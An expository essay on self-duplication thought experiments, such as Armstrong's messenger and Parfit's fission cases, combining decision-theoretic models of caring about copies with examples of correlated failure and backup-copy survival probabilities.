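# Copying yourself or taking the risk alone: thought experiments on self-duplication, odds and values

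## The messenger in the hole, and the ideas needed to discuss it

In a thought experiment on self-duplication, a person goes through an imaginary process that leaves two or more people who each remember being her. Philosophers use such cases mainly to study what it takes for one person to go on existing through time, but the cases also pose a problem of choice. Suppose someone can either make a copy of herself for certain or try something risky as a single individual, but not both. What she should do depends on the odds, on what she wants, and on whether she regards the copy as herself, as a stranger, or as something in between.

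In *Duplication versus probability*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) describes a messenger who falls into a deep hole while hurrying to her general with urgent news. At the bottom she finds a lever that will create a duplicate of her outside if she pulls it. She could instead break the lever open and use its wiring to climb out, which she thinks has a 50% chance of working. Armstrong thinks she should obviously pull the lever if the message is her top priority, because the duplicate knows the message, is already outside and is certain to deliver it.

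One reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out a gap in the story. The messenger could pull the lever, let the duplicate run to the general, and then tear out the wiring and try the climb as well. To force her to choose, we have to add, somewhat arbitrarily, that making the duplicate destroys the machinery. This also stops her from pulling the lever repeatedly to make more duplicates.

The usual way to compare a sure thing with a gamble is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If a delivered message is worth 100 and an undelivered one 0, the climb has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and the lever has an expected value of 1 × 100 = 100. But this calculation counts only deliveries, so it leaves out the woman who is still at the bottom of the hole after the lever has worked, now without any wiring to climb.

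Armstrong uses the story to make a point about probability. If the messenger climbs, there is a 50% chance that she ends up outside and a 50% chance that she stays inside. The lever also produces an even split, since one of the two women who remember falling in is outside and the other is inside. Armstrong denies that these are the same prospect. The climb might leave nobody outside to reach the general, whereas the lever guarantees that one of the women is outside to deliver the message. Whether a split resembles a chance in some other respect is disputed.

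### What the messenger wants

Armstrong's verdict depends on the messenger putting the message first. He allows that some selfish agents would rate the lever and the climb the same. He calls what such agents value *indexical*, a term for words like "I", "here" and "now", which pick out different things depending on who uses them, where and when. An indexical (or self-regarding) goal mentions the agent, as in "*I* get out of the hole". An impersonal (or non-indexical) goal, such as "the message arrives", does not mention the agent, so anyone can meet it.

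Suppose the woman in the hole is a runner in a race instead of a messenger, and she wants to win in person. The duplicate can still reach the finishing line first. The duplicate will think the runner has won, since she remembers the training, the starting gun and the fall. The woman in the hole may well think the runner has not. Both know exactly what the lever did and who crossed the line, but they disagree about whether the duplicate's win is the kind of win the runner wanted.

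Or suppose she is merely thirsty, and the only water is outside. Here it would not even settle things to agree that the duplicate is "me". Both women start out thirsty, one of them drinks, and the other stays dry-mouthed in the hole. One victory is enough to win a race, but each successor has a thirst of her own. ("Successor" here means any later person who is psychologically continuous with the agent who made the choice, whether one calls that person the original or the copy.)

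If a drink is worth 100 and thirst 0, the climb is again worth 50. The value of the lever depends on how the messenger counts her successors, even though the odds stay the same. If she cares only about the woman who keeps the old body, the lever is worth 0 to her, and she should climb. If she cares equally about both successors and takes the average, the lever is worth 50, and she has no reason to prefer either option. Averaging like this is one way to be the sort of selfish agent Armstrong mentions. If it is enough for her that some successor drinks, the lever is worth 100, as it was with the message.

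### Replicas and halves

Many people will be inclined to care only about the woman in the old body, partly because of how the lever works. It leaves the original woman where she was and makes a replica from scratch, which is called asymmetrical duplication.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a case with the same structure. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body and sends the record by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a replica out of new matter. The old scanner destroyed the traveller's body. The new one leaves him alive but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days while his Replica lives for another forty years. They talk by two-way television. The Replica promises to care for the traveller's wife and children and to finish his book, since he has all the drafts and intentions. The traveller admits that the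 Replica can finish it as well as he could. The book is in the same position as the general's message, because it will reach the printer whichever of them finishes it. But the traveller will still die, and he finds all this only a little consoling.

In symmetrical duplication, which philosophers call fission, neither resulting person has a better claim than the other to be the original. In Parfit's example, My Division, he is one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, so surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Both of the people who wake up believe that they are Parfit, seem to remember his life and have his character. Parfit concedes that this will probably remain impossible, because surgeons are unlikely ever to be able to divide the lower brain without impairing it, but he regards that as a merely technical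 obstacle. He thinks one person's consciousness has already been divided into two streams, in patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, and this is the feature that might have seemed impossible in principle.

Some philosophers doubt that such stories teach us anything. Parfit quotes W. V. Quine's complaint that they treat our words as having more logical force than our past needs have given them. Parfit replies that most of us react to these cases with strong beliefs about ourselves, not about words.

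### Why two successors cannot both be her

Martin, Barresi and Giovannelli (1998), in *Fission Examples in the Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Personal Identity Debate*, found that eighteenth-century writers already knew fission examples, and that by the end of the century they had suggested that personal identity is not what matters in survival. The discussion was then forgotten. In 1963 Sydney Shoemaker imagined a brain transplant, and in 1967 David Wiggins varied the operation so that each half of the brain went into a different body. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, built an argument on Wiggins's version. The lecturer in *Identity and Continuity of Experience* reports that the philosopher Terence Penelhum thought Parfit's article had largely transformed the subject within a few years.

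The argument depends on a distinction between two senses of "the same". Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, meaning one and the same ball. Another reader of Armstrong's essay objected that the duplicate cannot be the messenger, because she has different surroundings and therefore a different brain state. That is a qualitative difference, and it doesn't show that she is a different person. A messenger who climbed out on the wires would have new surroundings too, and nobody would doubt that she was the same person.

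The real obstacle is that there are two successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls the people who wake up after a fission Lefty and Righty. If you were both of them, and Lefty was hungry while Righty was not, you would be hungry and not hungry at the same time, which is a contradiction. Lefty and Righty would also have to be the same person as each other, but they are two different people.

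Parfit reasons in small steps about what happens to a person who divides. You would survive if surgeons moved your whole brain into another body. You could survive with half a brain, as some people have after a stroke or an injury. It seems to follow that you would survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. If they transplanted both halves instead, it would be strange for you to die because more of the operation succeeded. As Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" You can hardly have survived as Lefty alone or as Righty alone, since nothing favours either, and you can't be identical with each of them. The view that Lefty and Righty are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind implies that, if they lived apart for many years, then met as strangers and played tennis, one person would be playing against himself.

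Parfit responds by giving up the assumption that identity is what makes survival worth having. In the later book, he argues that the best description of fission is that neither successor is the original person. But the original person stands to each of them in a relation that would have been enough for survival if surgeons had destroyed the other half of the brain. He calls this relation R. It consists of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness means direct links, such as the one between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Continuity means overlapping chains of enough such links.

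Personal identity (PI) is then relation R together with uniqueness (U), the fact that R holds between the earlier person and only one later person:

PI = R + U

Fission removes U but leaves R intact. Nothing between you and Lefty changes if somebody in the next bed has the other half of your brain, so Parfit argues that U can add little or nothing to the value of R. He compares a man who regards division as death to a man who regards taking a drug that would double his years of life as death. In fission, the extra years run side by side. Relation R is therefore *what matters in survival*, Parfit's phrase for whatever gives a person reason for self-interested concern about someone in the future.

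The argument depends most on the premise that only the intrinsic nature of a relation can matter much. But people care about being someone's only spouse or a book's only author. Parfit grants that uniqueness may have a little value of its own, but anyone who thinks it has a great deal will resist his conclusion here.

Applying the conclusion to the messenger in the hole also requires a further step. Lefty and Righty each have half of the old brain, and their memories reach them in a nearly normal way, whereas the duplicate outside the hole has no part of the messenger's brain. Parfit holds that any cause of relation R will do, and hence that having a Replica is about as good as ordinary survival. Other philosophers who share his general approach might require the normal cause. They can accept everything he claims about divided brains and still regard the duplicate as a stranger who has the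 messenger's memories.

Philosophers who treat identity as central disagree about what the lever does. If a person is a living organism, or goes where her body goes, then the messenger is the woman below and the woman above is somebody new. Others hold that a later person is you only if she is psychologically continuous with you *and nobody else is*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "non-branching" view implies that if copying a brain state counts as continuity, merely copying yours would end your existence, even though the process did you no harm. The messenger would then cease to exist when she pulled the lever.

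David Lewis tried to save the link between identity and what matters by counting people differently. The lecture notes *Survival and Identity* set out his reply to Parfit, in which a person is a whole made up of momentary stages spread over time. Two persons can share some of their stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, if copying preserves relation R, two messengers fell into the hole, sharing one body and one set of thoughts, and the lever only separated them. Parfit calls the proposal elegant and ingenious but rejects it.

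A messenger who cares only about the message can ignore all of this. She needs only to compare the odds, and a sure delivery beats a 50% chance of one, however philosophers describe the woman who makes it. If she also wants something for herself, she must consider more than the odds. A race and a drink of water require different things of the people who come after her, and she must decide whether the woman outside is as good as herself and how much weight to give the woman left below. Her choice therefore depends on the odds, what she wants, and how she counts her successors.

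## When only the result matters, and when the agent matters too

If the messenger wants only for the general to hear the news, she only needs to compare the chance of delivery if she copies herself with the chance if she goes alone. She doesn't have to decide first whether the copy is her, because the usual theory of rational choice requires only that we know which outcomes she prefers and how likely each one is. She has to care about the outcomes, as Price (2008) points out in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, but she doesn't have to experience them.

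If someone bets on whether a child will be happy on some future date, her bets reveal how much the child's happiness is worth to her now, which may differ from what it will be worth to the child. Price thinks the same holds when the future person is the bettor herself, since her own later experiences are only one kind of thing she may have preferences about. He imagines creatures who live too briefly to see the results of any decision. They would choose as people do on their deathbeds, preferring some futures to others even though they won't be present in any of them, and ordinary decision theory would work perfectly well for them.

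He tests the idea with a story about reincarnation. A man who expects to die soon must choose between several plans for a group of children. He knows exactly how happy each plan will make each child, and he wants to maximize their total happiness. Then he learns that he will come back as one of the children. If he will still care about the whole group when he comes back, he will want what he wants now, so he has no reason to switch plans. If he will instead have only that child's own selfish wishes, he still has no reason to switch, because he already knew there would be a child with those wishes.

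The news could still lead him to stop caring about the group and care only about whichever child will be him. He would then have to weigh each child's happiness by the chance that he will be that child. Price finds this change intelligible but thinks it absurd to say that rationality demands it. A rational person acts on what matters to him at the time of the choice, which may or may not include his own survival.

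For the messenger, learning which of the two women will "really" be her is like learning about the reincarnation. If she cares only about delivering the message, she should pull the lever even if she firmly believes that it will end her life and send a stranger to the general. But Price's argument shows only that she can have such preferences without being irrational. If she does care what happens to her, she learns from the argument only that she should act on whatever concern she has.

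In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden makes a similar argument about belief. A woman steps into a teletransporter in New York, which vaporises her and builds one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. The Los Angeles duplicate then learns something new. Hedden argues that what she should believe depends on the evidence she has now, and that nobody needs to work out first whether she is the woman from New York. The paper covers only belief, but his later book *Reasons without Persons*, which Dizikes (2026) quotes in *Using reason, again and again*, extends the claim to the requirements of rationality in general. One could accept it for belief and still hesitate over desire, because evidence supports the same conclusion for anyone who has it, whereas a drink relieves the thirst of only the woman who drinks it.

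*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) describes an extreme form of the purely impersonal agent, someone obsessed with a single cause, such as making more paperclips or awaiting the Messiah, who treats her own life and pleasure as secondary. Copies of such an agent all want the same thing, whereas copies of a selfish agent want different things even if they would describe their wishes in the same words. Armstrong compares the selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. After the lever has worked, both women can say "I want what is best for me", but they will disagree about who should get the only flask of water.

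### Putting weights on the two women

Most messengers would care about getting out as well as about the message. A small model illustrates how much wanting to get out changes the decision. Neither Armstrong nor Price proposed this model, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Let V be the value of a delivered message, s the value of being outside, L the badness of staying in the hole, and p the chance that the climb succeeds. If the messenger climbs, there is only one woman to think about afterwards. Either she gets out and delivers the message, or she stays where she is and the general hears nothing:

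climb = p(V + s) − (1 − p)L

If she pulls the lever, the message is certain to arrive, but one woman is outside and the other is in the hole. The messenger gives weight *a* to the woman outside and weight *b* to the woman inside. A weight of 1 means that she cares about that woman as much as she would ordinarily care about herself, and a weight of 0 means that she doesn't care about her at all:

lever = V + as − bL

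The break-even probability, p*, is the chance of success at which the climb is exactly as good as the lever. To find it, we set the two expressions equal, add L to both sides and divide by V + s + L:

p* = (V + as + (1 − b)L) / (V + s + L)

The numerator is how much better the lever is than a failed climb, and the denominator is how much better a successful climb is than a failed one. So p* is the lever's position on a scale from a failed climb at 0 to a successful climb at 1, and she should climb only if her chance of success is greater than p*.

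Suppose V is 100, s is 40 and L is 20. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for someone with no message to deliver, so V is 0.

| How the messenger counts the two women | a | b | Value of the lever | p* with the message | p* without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the woman in the old body | 0 | 1 | 80 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Half weight for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 110 | 0.8125 | 0.5 |
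| Full weight for each | 1 | 1 | 120 | 0.875 | about 0.67 |

In the first row, the messenger regards the duplicate as a useful stranger. Pulling the lever guarantees that the message is delivered and that she stays in the hole, which comes to 100 − 20 = 80. She should gamble on climbing out only if her chance is above 62.5%. At the 50% of the original story, the climb is worth 60, so she should pull the lever. This holds even though she places no value on the duplicate's freedom, because getting the message delivered is enough to outweigh her wish to get out.

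With half weights, the duplicate's freedom counts for 20 and the other woman's confinement for −10, so the lever's value rises to 110. The messenger now has some personal stake in what happens outside, and she needs a chance above 81.25% to give up a guaranteed delivery. With full weights, one woman's freedom adds 40 and the other's confinement subtracts 20. The lever is then worth 120, and she needs a chance above 87.5%.

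Caring more about her successors can weaken the messenger's case for copying. Full weights come out above half weights here only because the good of being outside outweighs the harm of being in the hole. If the numbers are swapped, so that s is 20 and L is 40, half weights still give 0.8125, but full weights fall to 0.75. A messenger who cares fully about both women also has to count all the misery of the one in the hole, which the lever guarantees.

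If s and L are both 0, only the message matters. Then p* is 1 whatever weights she uses, and she should pull the lever unless the climb is certain to work. *Duplication versus probability* treats this verdict as obvious, but in the model it requires her to attach no importance to being in the hole, or very little compared with the message.

If V is 0, the woman in the hole is merely thirsty, or wants to get out for her own sake. When she cares only about the woman in the old body, the lever is worth nothing to her, and any chance of climbing out is better. With half weights, the lever is as good as a climb with a 50% chance of success. With full weights, the lever is worth 40 − 20 = 20, and the climb is equally good if its chance of success is two in three.

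### What the weights measure

When the two weights add up to one and there is no message, p* equals *a*, whatever the values of s and L. We could therefore find out how much a thirsty woman cares about the duplicate by raising the odds of the climb until she hesitates. If she hesitates at 30%, her weight on the woman outside is 0.3.

In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Greaves (2004) uses weights of this kind for a person who knows she will divide. Parfit's view gives her a reason to care about all her successors, but Greaves notes that it leaves open how she should weigh one against another. Suppose she hates olives and likes chocolate. If she signs a form, somebody will force-feed olives to one of her successors and give chocolate to the other. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. When the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, she should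 sign only if she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

A person with half weights and a person with full weights would both be indifferent about the form, because that choice depends only on how much one successor counts against the other. The choice about the lever also depends on how much two successors count against one, so the two people could choose differently. The person with half weights divides a fixed amount of concern between the successors, as she would between the possible outcomes of a gamble. The person with full weights has a whole person's worth of concern for each successor, as she might for each of two children.

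One argument for weights that add up to one starts from branching indifference, the principle that a rational agent should not care about a split that brings no reward or punishment to anyone. Wallace (2007), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, uses the principle for quantum branching but grants that it is not obvious. He asks why he should not care whether there will be one of him or a thousand in ten minutes' time.

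Anyone who uses full weights has to answer that question before doing the sum. In the model, being in the hole is worth −20, which implies the woman below would be better off not existing. Suppose the messenger decides this is too gloomy, and values life in the hole at 10 and life outside at 70. The gap is still 60, and for half weights p* is still 0.8125. But for full weights, the lever is now worth 100 + 70 + 10 = 180, while a climb certain to succeed is worth only 170. She should pull the lever even if she could simply walk out, because she now counts an extra woman in a hole as a good thing. Some people will accept this, and others will take it as a reason to doubt full weights.

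The weights need not add up to one or two. On the view that a person survives only if she has a single successor, the messenger may think that pulling the lever ends her existence and leaves two new women behind. If she cares about neither of them, the lever is worth only the 100 for the message, and p* is 0.75. Oddly, this is higher than the 0.625 for the messenger who thinks she will stay in the hole, because the calculation values ceasing to exist at 0 and the hole at −20. If she instead values ceasing to exist at −60, the lever's value drops to 40 and p* to 0.375, so she should take her 50% chance on the wires.

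### Whose weights, and when

So far the messenger has chosen her weights before touching the lever, but she may disagree with them afterwards. A comment on Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to become two people, one of whom will then choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give away the two units, since both people will come from him. After the copying, the chooser will keep the single unit, since he is still an egoist and the other man's pleasure is no longer his.

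The same thing can happen in the hole. A messenger with half weights and a 70% chance of climbing out should pull the lever, because her break-even probability is 81.25%. The woman who remains below will then regret the choice, because for her a 62.5% chance would have been enough to justify attempting the climb instead. She need not have learned anything new. She knew beforehand that there would be a woman in the hole, and now she is that woman. Her regret comes too late to affect the original decision, but the messenger would be wise to expect it.

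The weights a selfish messenger should use may depend on how selfishness is defined. Armstrong argues that it is considerably harder to define than altruism, and he distinguishes two versions. A physically selfish agent identifies herself with her own body and places no value on a world in which a copy exists and she does not. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whoever is psychologically the same as her when only one such person exists, but when there are two, each cares only about herself. Suppose a lever created a copy of the messenger outside and dissolved the original below. A physically selfish messenger would regard this as her death, even though the message would be delivered, while a psychologically selfish messenger would regard it as an escape.

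With the ordinary lever, the physically selfish messenger gives full weight to the woman inside and none to the woman outside. It is less clear what the psychologically selfish messenger should do, because she has to choose before she is duplicated, and her selfishness singles out one woman only afterwards. Armstrong suggests in a footnote that we should infer a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences, rather than expect to deduce preferences from a theory of identity, and that this concept may differ between agents. The model also starts from preferences, since it takes the weights as given, so it can't help a messenger who doesn't know what weights to use and hoped to get them from philosophy.

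David Lewis's view, that two people share the body before the split, creates a different difficulty. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) defends this view against the charge that it has strange ethical consequences. He holds that before the split neither person can single himself out with "I". Each can think only "we", which is ambiguous between "all of us" and "some of us". If this is right, the messengers in the hole can still give one weight to whoever will be outside and another to whoever will be inside, but neither messenger can ask which weight applies to her.

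### Should she add up at all?

The model also assumes that a gain to one woman can make up for a loss to the other. Price objects to this assumption with a story about a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to grow a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it, which seems well worth the small risks. On the way there, he learns that the surgeons will copy the whole of him, cut the good right leg off the copy and sew it onto him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs, and when he complains, someone will show him the consent form he remembers signing.

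Price would be much less happy with this arrangement, even if he were guaranteed to be the man with two legs. He compares it to distributive justice, where a weighted sum always allows small gains to many people to outweigh a large loss to one. Someone who thinks this way about her successors might set a floor and refuse to knowingly let any of them fall below it just for a modest benefit to the others.

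In a panel discussion that Price describes, Greaves replied that ordinary problems of justice are different because the people in them are not all "me". Price answers that decision theory has a place for only one "me", the person choosing, and that she may care about a future group in whatever way she likes. His answer is a fair defence of the swimmer's right to refuse, but it does not show that a messenger who is content to add things up is making a mistake.

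The hole is a weaker example than the clinic because there was already a woman in it. The lever leaves her where she was and takes away only her chance of using the wires, whereas the surgeons create a man in order to take his leg. A strict rule against knowingly leaving a successor in misery would still count against the lever, which is certain to leave a woman below, and in favour of the climb, which only might. But if the messenger sets her floor at her current position, the lever doesn't put anyone much below it.

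### When the lever might fail

The original story compares a perfect lever with an imperfect climb, and a real machine for copying people would probably fail sometimes. Let q be the chance that the lever works. Suppose that when it fails, it makes no duplicate and burns out, so that the messenger is alone in the hole and can't climb. The lever is then worth:

q(V + as − bL) − (1 − q)L

If we set this equal to the value of the climb, the new break-even probability is q times the old one. A lever that works 80% of the time lowers 0.625 to 0.5, 0.8125 to 0.65, and 0.875 to 0.7. The messenger who cares only about the woman in the old body is then indifferent between the lever and a climb with a 50% chance of success. For the messenger who cares only about the message, p* falls from 1 to 0.8, which means choosing whichever method is more likely to deliver it.

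A lever could also fail by making a healthy duplicate who has forgotten the message. The woman outside would still be free and only the delivery would be uncertain, so the lever would be worth qV + as − bL. With q at 0.8, the three break-even probabilities are 0.5, 0.6875 and 0.75. The first is the same as with a lever that burns out, because a messenger who doesn't care about the duplicate doesn't mind whether the machine makes a forgetful one or none. The other two are higher, because the messenger still values the duplicate's freedom.

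### Pulling the lever first and climbing afterwards

If the machinery survives, the messenger can use the loophole that one of Armstrong's readers found and climb out after the duplicate has left. With a reliable lever, this plan is worth:

V + as + b(ps − (1 − p)L)

The plan is better than the lever alone whenever the messenger gives some weight to the woman below and the climb has some chance of working. In the model, a failed climb leaves the woman no worse off than if she had stayed put. With our numbers and a 50% chance that the climb works, the plan is worth 110 to a messenger who cares only about the old body, 125 with half weights and 150 with full weights. The lever alone is worth 80, 110 and 120 in the same three cases, and the climb alone is worth 60.

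The plan also beats the climb alone whenever the message has some value, the climb is less than certain to succeed and the two weights add up to at least one. The exception is a messenger who regards duplication itself as a loss. If she thinks the lever will end her existence and cares about neither of the new women, it doesn't matter to her whether one of them later climbs out. The plan is worth 100 to her, the same as the lever alone, and she should prefer to climb straight away if her chance of success is above 75%.

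If the messenger cares only about the message, climbing after a successful duplication adds nothing, since the duplicate is already on her way. But if the lever is unreliable and a failed attempt leaves the wiring intact, she can pull the lever first and climb only if no duplicate appears. If the lever works 80% of the time and the climb succeeds 50% of the time, the message gets through 90% of the time. This assumes the two failures are independent, which is doubtful when the lever and the makeshift rope come from the same old machine.

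To turn the story back into a dilemma, we have to rule out the combined plan. The opposite order is already impossible, because the messenger must break the lever open to reach the wires. Having the lever destroy the machinery is enough to rule out the plan. The reader who found the loophole suggested that the machine might hold only enough material for one duplicate, but that isn't enough, because it would prevent repeated copying and still leave the wiring in place.

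Making the climb dangerous would be a more natural way to close the loophole, but it would work only at some chances of success. Suppose that a failed climber falls and ends up at −100 instead of −20. Once the duplicate has gone, the woman below should climb only if her chance is above about 57%, so at 50% she should stay where she is. The danger also makes climbing a worse choice to begin with, raising p* from 0.625 to 0.75 for the messenger who cares only about the old body. At a chance near 0.75, the woman below would want to climb after all, so the loophole is open again. Only removing the wiring, or the time to use it, excludes the combined plan at every chance of success.

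The woman below must also be beyond rescue. The reader who found the loophole was trying to save her from dying there, but the duplicate knows where the hole is and could come back with a rope after speaking to the general. Then even a messenger who cared only about her old body would expect to be out by evening if she used the lever, and climbing would be better for her only if it were nearly certain to succeed.

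## More than one copy: the shape of the goal and shared failure

Extra duplicates are useful only if each one might fail to deliver the message. Suppose one pull of the lever makes five duplicates and burns out the machinery. The duplicates appear on the far side of a ravine, on foot, in country full of enemy patrols, and each has a 20% chance of reaching the general. If the messenger climbs out on the wires instead, she will come up beside her horse, and she has a 50% chance of both getting out and reaching the general.

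Assume for now that one duplicate's luck has no bearing on another's. If each of n copies succeeds with chance r, they all fail with chance (1 − r)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

For five copies at 20% each, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67, which is better than a climb with a 50% chance. A messenger who cares only about delivery should therefore climb only if her own chance is above 67%. Three copies would give her 49%, slightly worse than that climb, and four would give her 59%. Each further copy adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail. She would need eleven copies to beat a climb with a 90% chance, and twenty-one to beat one with a 99% chance.

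Now suppose that the women are carrying medicine to a besieged town, and that every load saves as many lives as the last. The goal is then to maximize the expected number of successes, nr, which is 5 × 0.2 = 1 for the five copies. A single rider with one load can't exceed that, even if she is certain to arrive. She could do better than the copies if there were fewer of them, since four would deliver only 0.8 loads on average. She could also do better if her horse could carry more. With a 50% chance of delivering three loads, she would deliver 1.5 on average, more than the five women on foot.

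The copies deliver one load on average, but there is still a 33% chance that none arrives. If the town needs the first load more than the others, the answer lies between the two calculations. Suppose each load after the first is worth half as much as the first. The copies have a 0.67 chance of delivering at least one load, and the expected number of further loads is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The plan is therefore worth 0.67 + 0.33/2, or about 0.84 of a first load. A rider with one load should go alone if her chance of arriving is above 84%.

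Copying looks worst when every copy must succeed. The chance that all n copies succeed is r^n, which is about one in 3,000 for five copies at 20% each. Even very reliable copies do badly if there are enough of them. Suppose the messenger knows the general's plan of attack, and any duplicate the enemy catches might reveal it. If each of ten duplicates has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. One person with a 65% chance of keeping quiet would be safer than all ten. If the enemy can also question the woman in the hole, who knows as much as the duplicates do, the chance falls to 57%. For ten copies to be as safe as one person at 95%, each would have to be 99.5% reliable.

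Economists have names for these three kinds of goal. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much of a public good a community gets when its members contribute separately. Usually it is the sum of their contributions. Under his weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, as with a chain for which each person makes one link, and under his best-shot rule it is the largest, as when the community needs a single prize and anyone might win it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the same rules with a city whose defence may depend on the builders' total work on one wall, the height of that wall at its lowest point, or the height of the highest of several walls.

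Varian also points out that many systems mix these cases. A military message, for example, must reach the general without reaching the enemy. Suppose each duplicate has a 20% chance of delivering it, a 5% chance of being captured by the enemy and talking, and a 75% chance of getting lost harmlessly. The chance that the general hears the news and the enemy does not is 0.95^n − 0.75^n. This rises from 20% for one copy to about 56% for seven, then falls to 54% for ten and 36% for twenty, because the extra risk of capture outweighs the extra chance of delivery. If the messenger had a 60% chance of doing the job safely alone, she should refuse to make copies even if the lever let her choose how many.

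### When every copy fails for the same reason

These calculations all assume that the copies fail independently, but people who share all their memories are unlikely to. If the messenger remembers the map wrongly, all five duplicates will take the same wrong turn. Even if she remembers it perfectly, they may all have to cross the same bridge, and if it is out, none of them will get through.

Let c be the chance of a shared failure, meaning a cause that defeats all the copies at once, and let r now be each copy's chance of success if that doesn't happen. The chance that at least one gets through is:

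(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

The second factor is at most 1, so the result is at most 1 − c. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a flood has carried away the only bridge on the duplicates' side of the ravine. With r at 0.2, five copies now have a 47% chance of delivering the message, ten have 62% and twenty have 69%. Adding more copies can never raise the chance above 70%. The climb at 50% is now better than five copies, and a climb at 75% would be better than a thousand.

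This argument for going alone works only if the lone messenger escapes the shared cause. If the general has moved his camp without telling anyone, she won't find him either. Her chance then shrinks by the same factor as the copies' chance, so the comparison between them doesn't change. A mistake she made when learning the map has the same effect, because she would carry it up the wires with her. But a faulty copying machine threatens only the copies.

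Engineers have seen exact copies fail together. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two units that measured its position and movement, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. On the first flight, in June 1996, the backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the start of the main engine ignition sequence, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity had exceeded a limit in the software. The engineers had kept that software from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal velocity only a fifth as fast and so never reached the limit. The rocket's main computer then treated the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke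 up at 39 seconds.

A third identical unit would have shut down as well. The Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle, and noted that the software had switched off two healthy units. The corrections in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, included turning off the function that caused the failure after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor after detecting a fault, but not adding more copies of the unit.

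Using different people instead of copies may not avoid the problem of shared failure. Knight and Leveson tested this with software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases and compared its output with that of a program they had already tested heavily. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six made no errors. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

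Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a machine that rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same errors. They caution that their result might not extend to other programs. Still, if strangers at different universities made the same mistakes, five women who share one memory of a map are unlikely to do better.

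The messenger can reduce some shared risks before she pulls the lever. She can decide that whoever is nearest the oak will take the northern road and whoever is nearest the stream will take the southern one, and all the duplicates will remember this. Then a flooded bridge on one road won't stop all of them, but they will still share any false belief she had about where the roads go.

Whether likeness is a drawback, as it has been so far, depends on the goal. The table keeps each copy's chance of success fixed and compares copies who fail independently with copies who succeed or fail together.

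| Goal | Copies | If they fail independently | If they share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one message arrives | 5, at 20% each | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Expected loads of medicine | 5, at 20% each | 1 | 1 |
| The secret stays safe | 10, at 95% each | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Five messengers with a shared fate are no better than one. The average number of loads stays the same, although the town now gets either five loads or none. The secret is actually safer, because if the duplicates are so alike that they would all hold out or all talk under the same questioning, ten of them are no more dangerous than one. Varian reaches a similar result by another route. In his model people choose how much effort to make, and adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable if their costs differ, since a larger group is likely to include someone for whom effort is more costly. If they are all identical,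 the number of people makes no difference. (Whether copies would go on making the effort at all is a separate problem.)

### Backups that last for ever

The messenger needs to succeed only once, on one day, but someone who wants to exist forever has to succeed in every period. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) worked out how many copies this would take.

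Suppose each of N copies has a fixed, independent chance μ of being destroyed in any given year, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost. The group then dies out only if all N copies are destroyed in the same year, which happens with probability μ^N. If μ is 0.1, a single copy faces a 10% risk each year, while a group of three faces a 0.1% risk of dying out.

The chance that three copies last for T years is 0.999^T, which is about 37% for a thousand years and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. With ten copies, the yearly risk of losing them all falls to one in ten billion, and the group will probably last for billions of years. But any fixed number of copies will eventually die out, because each year multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor below 1, and the chance shrinks towards zero.

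The number of copies must therefore grow. If N(t) is the number in year t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − μ^N(t) over every future year. This infinite product stays above zero if no factor is zero and the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Adding one copy every year is more than enough. With μ at 0.1, the risks are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which add up to about 0.11, and the chance of surviving forever is about 89%. Nearly all the risk comes in the first year, when there is only one copy.

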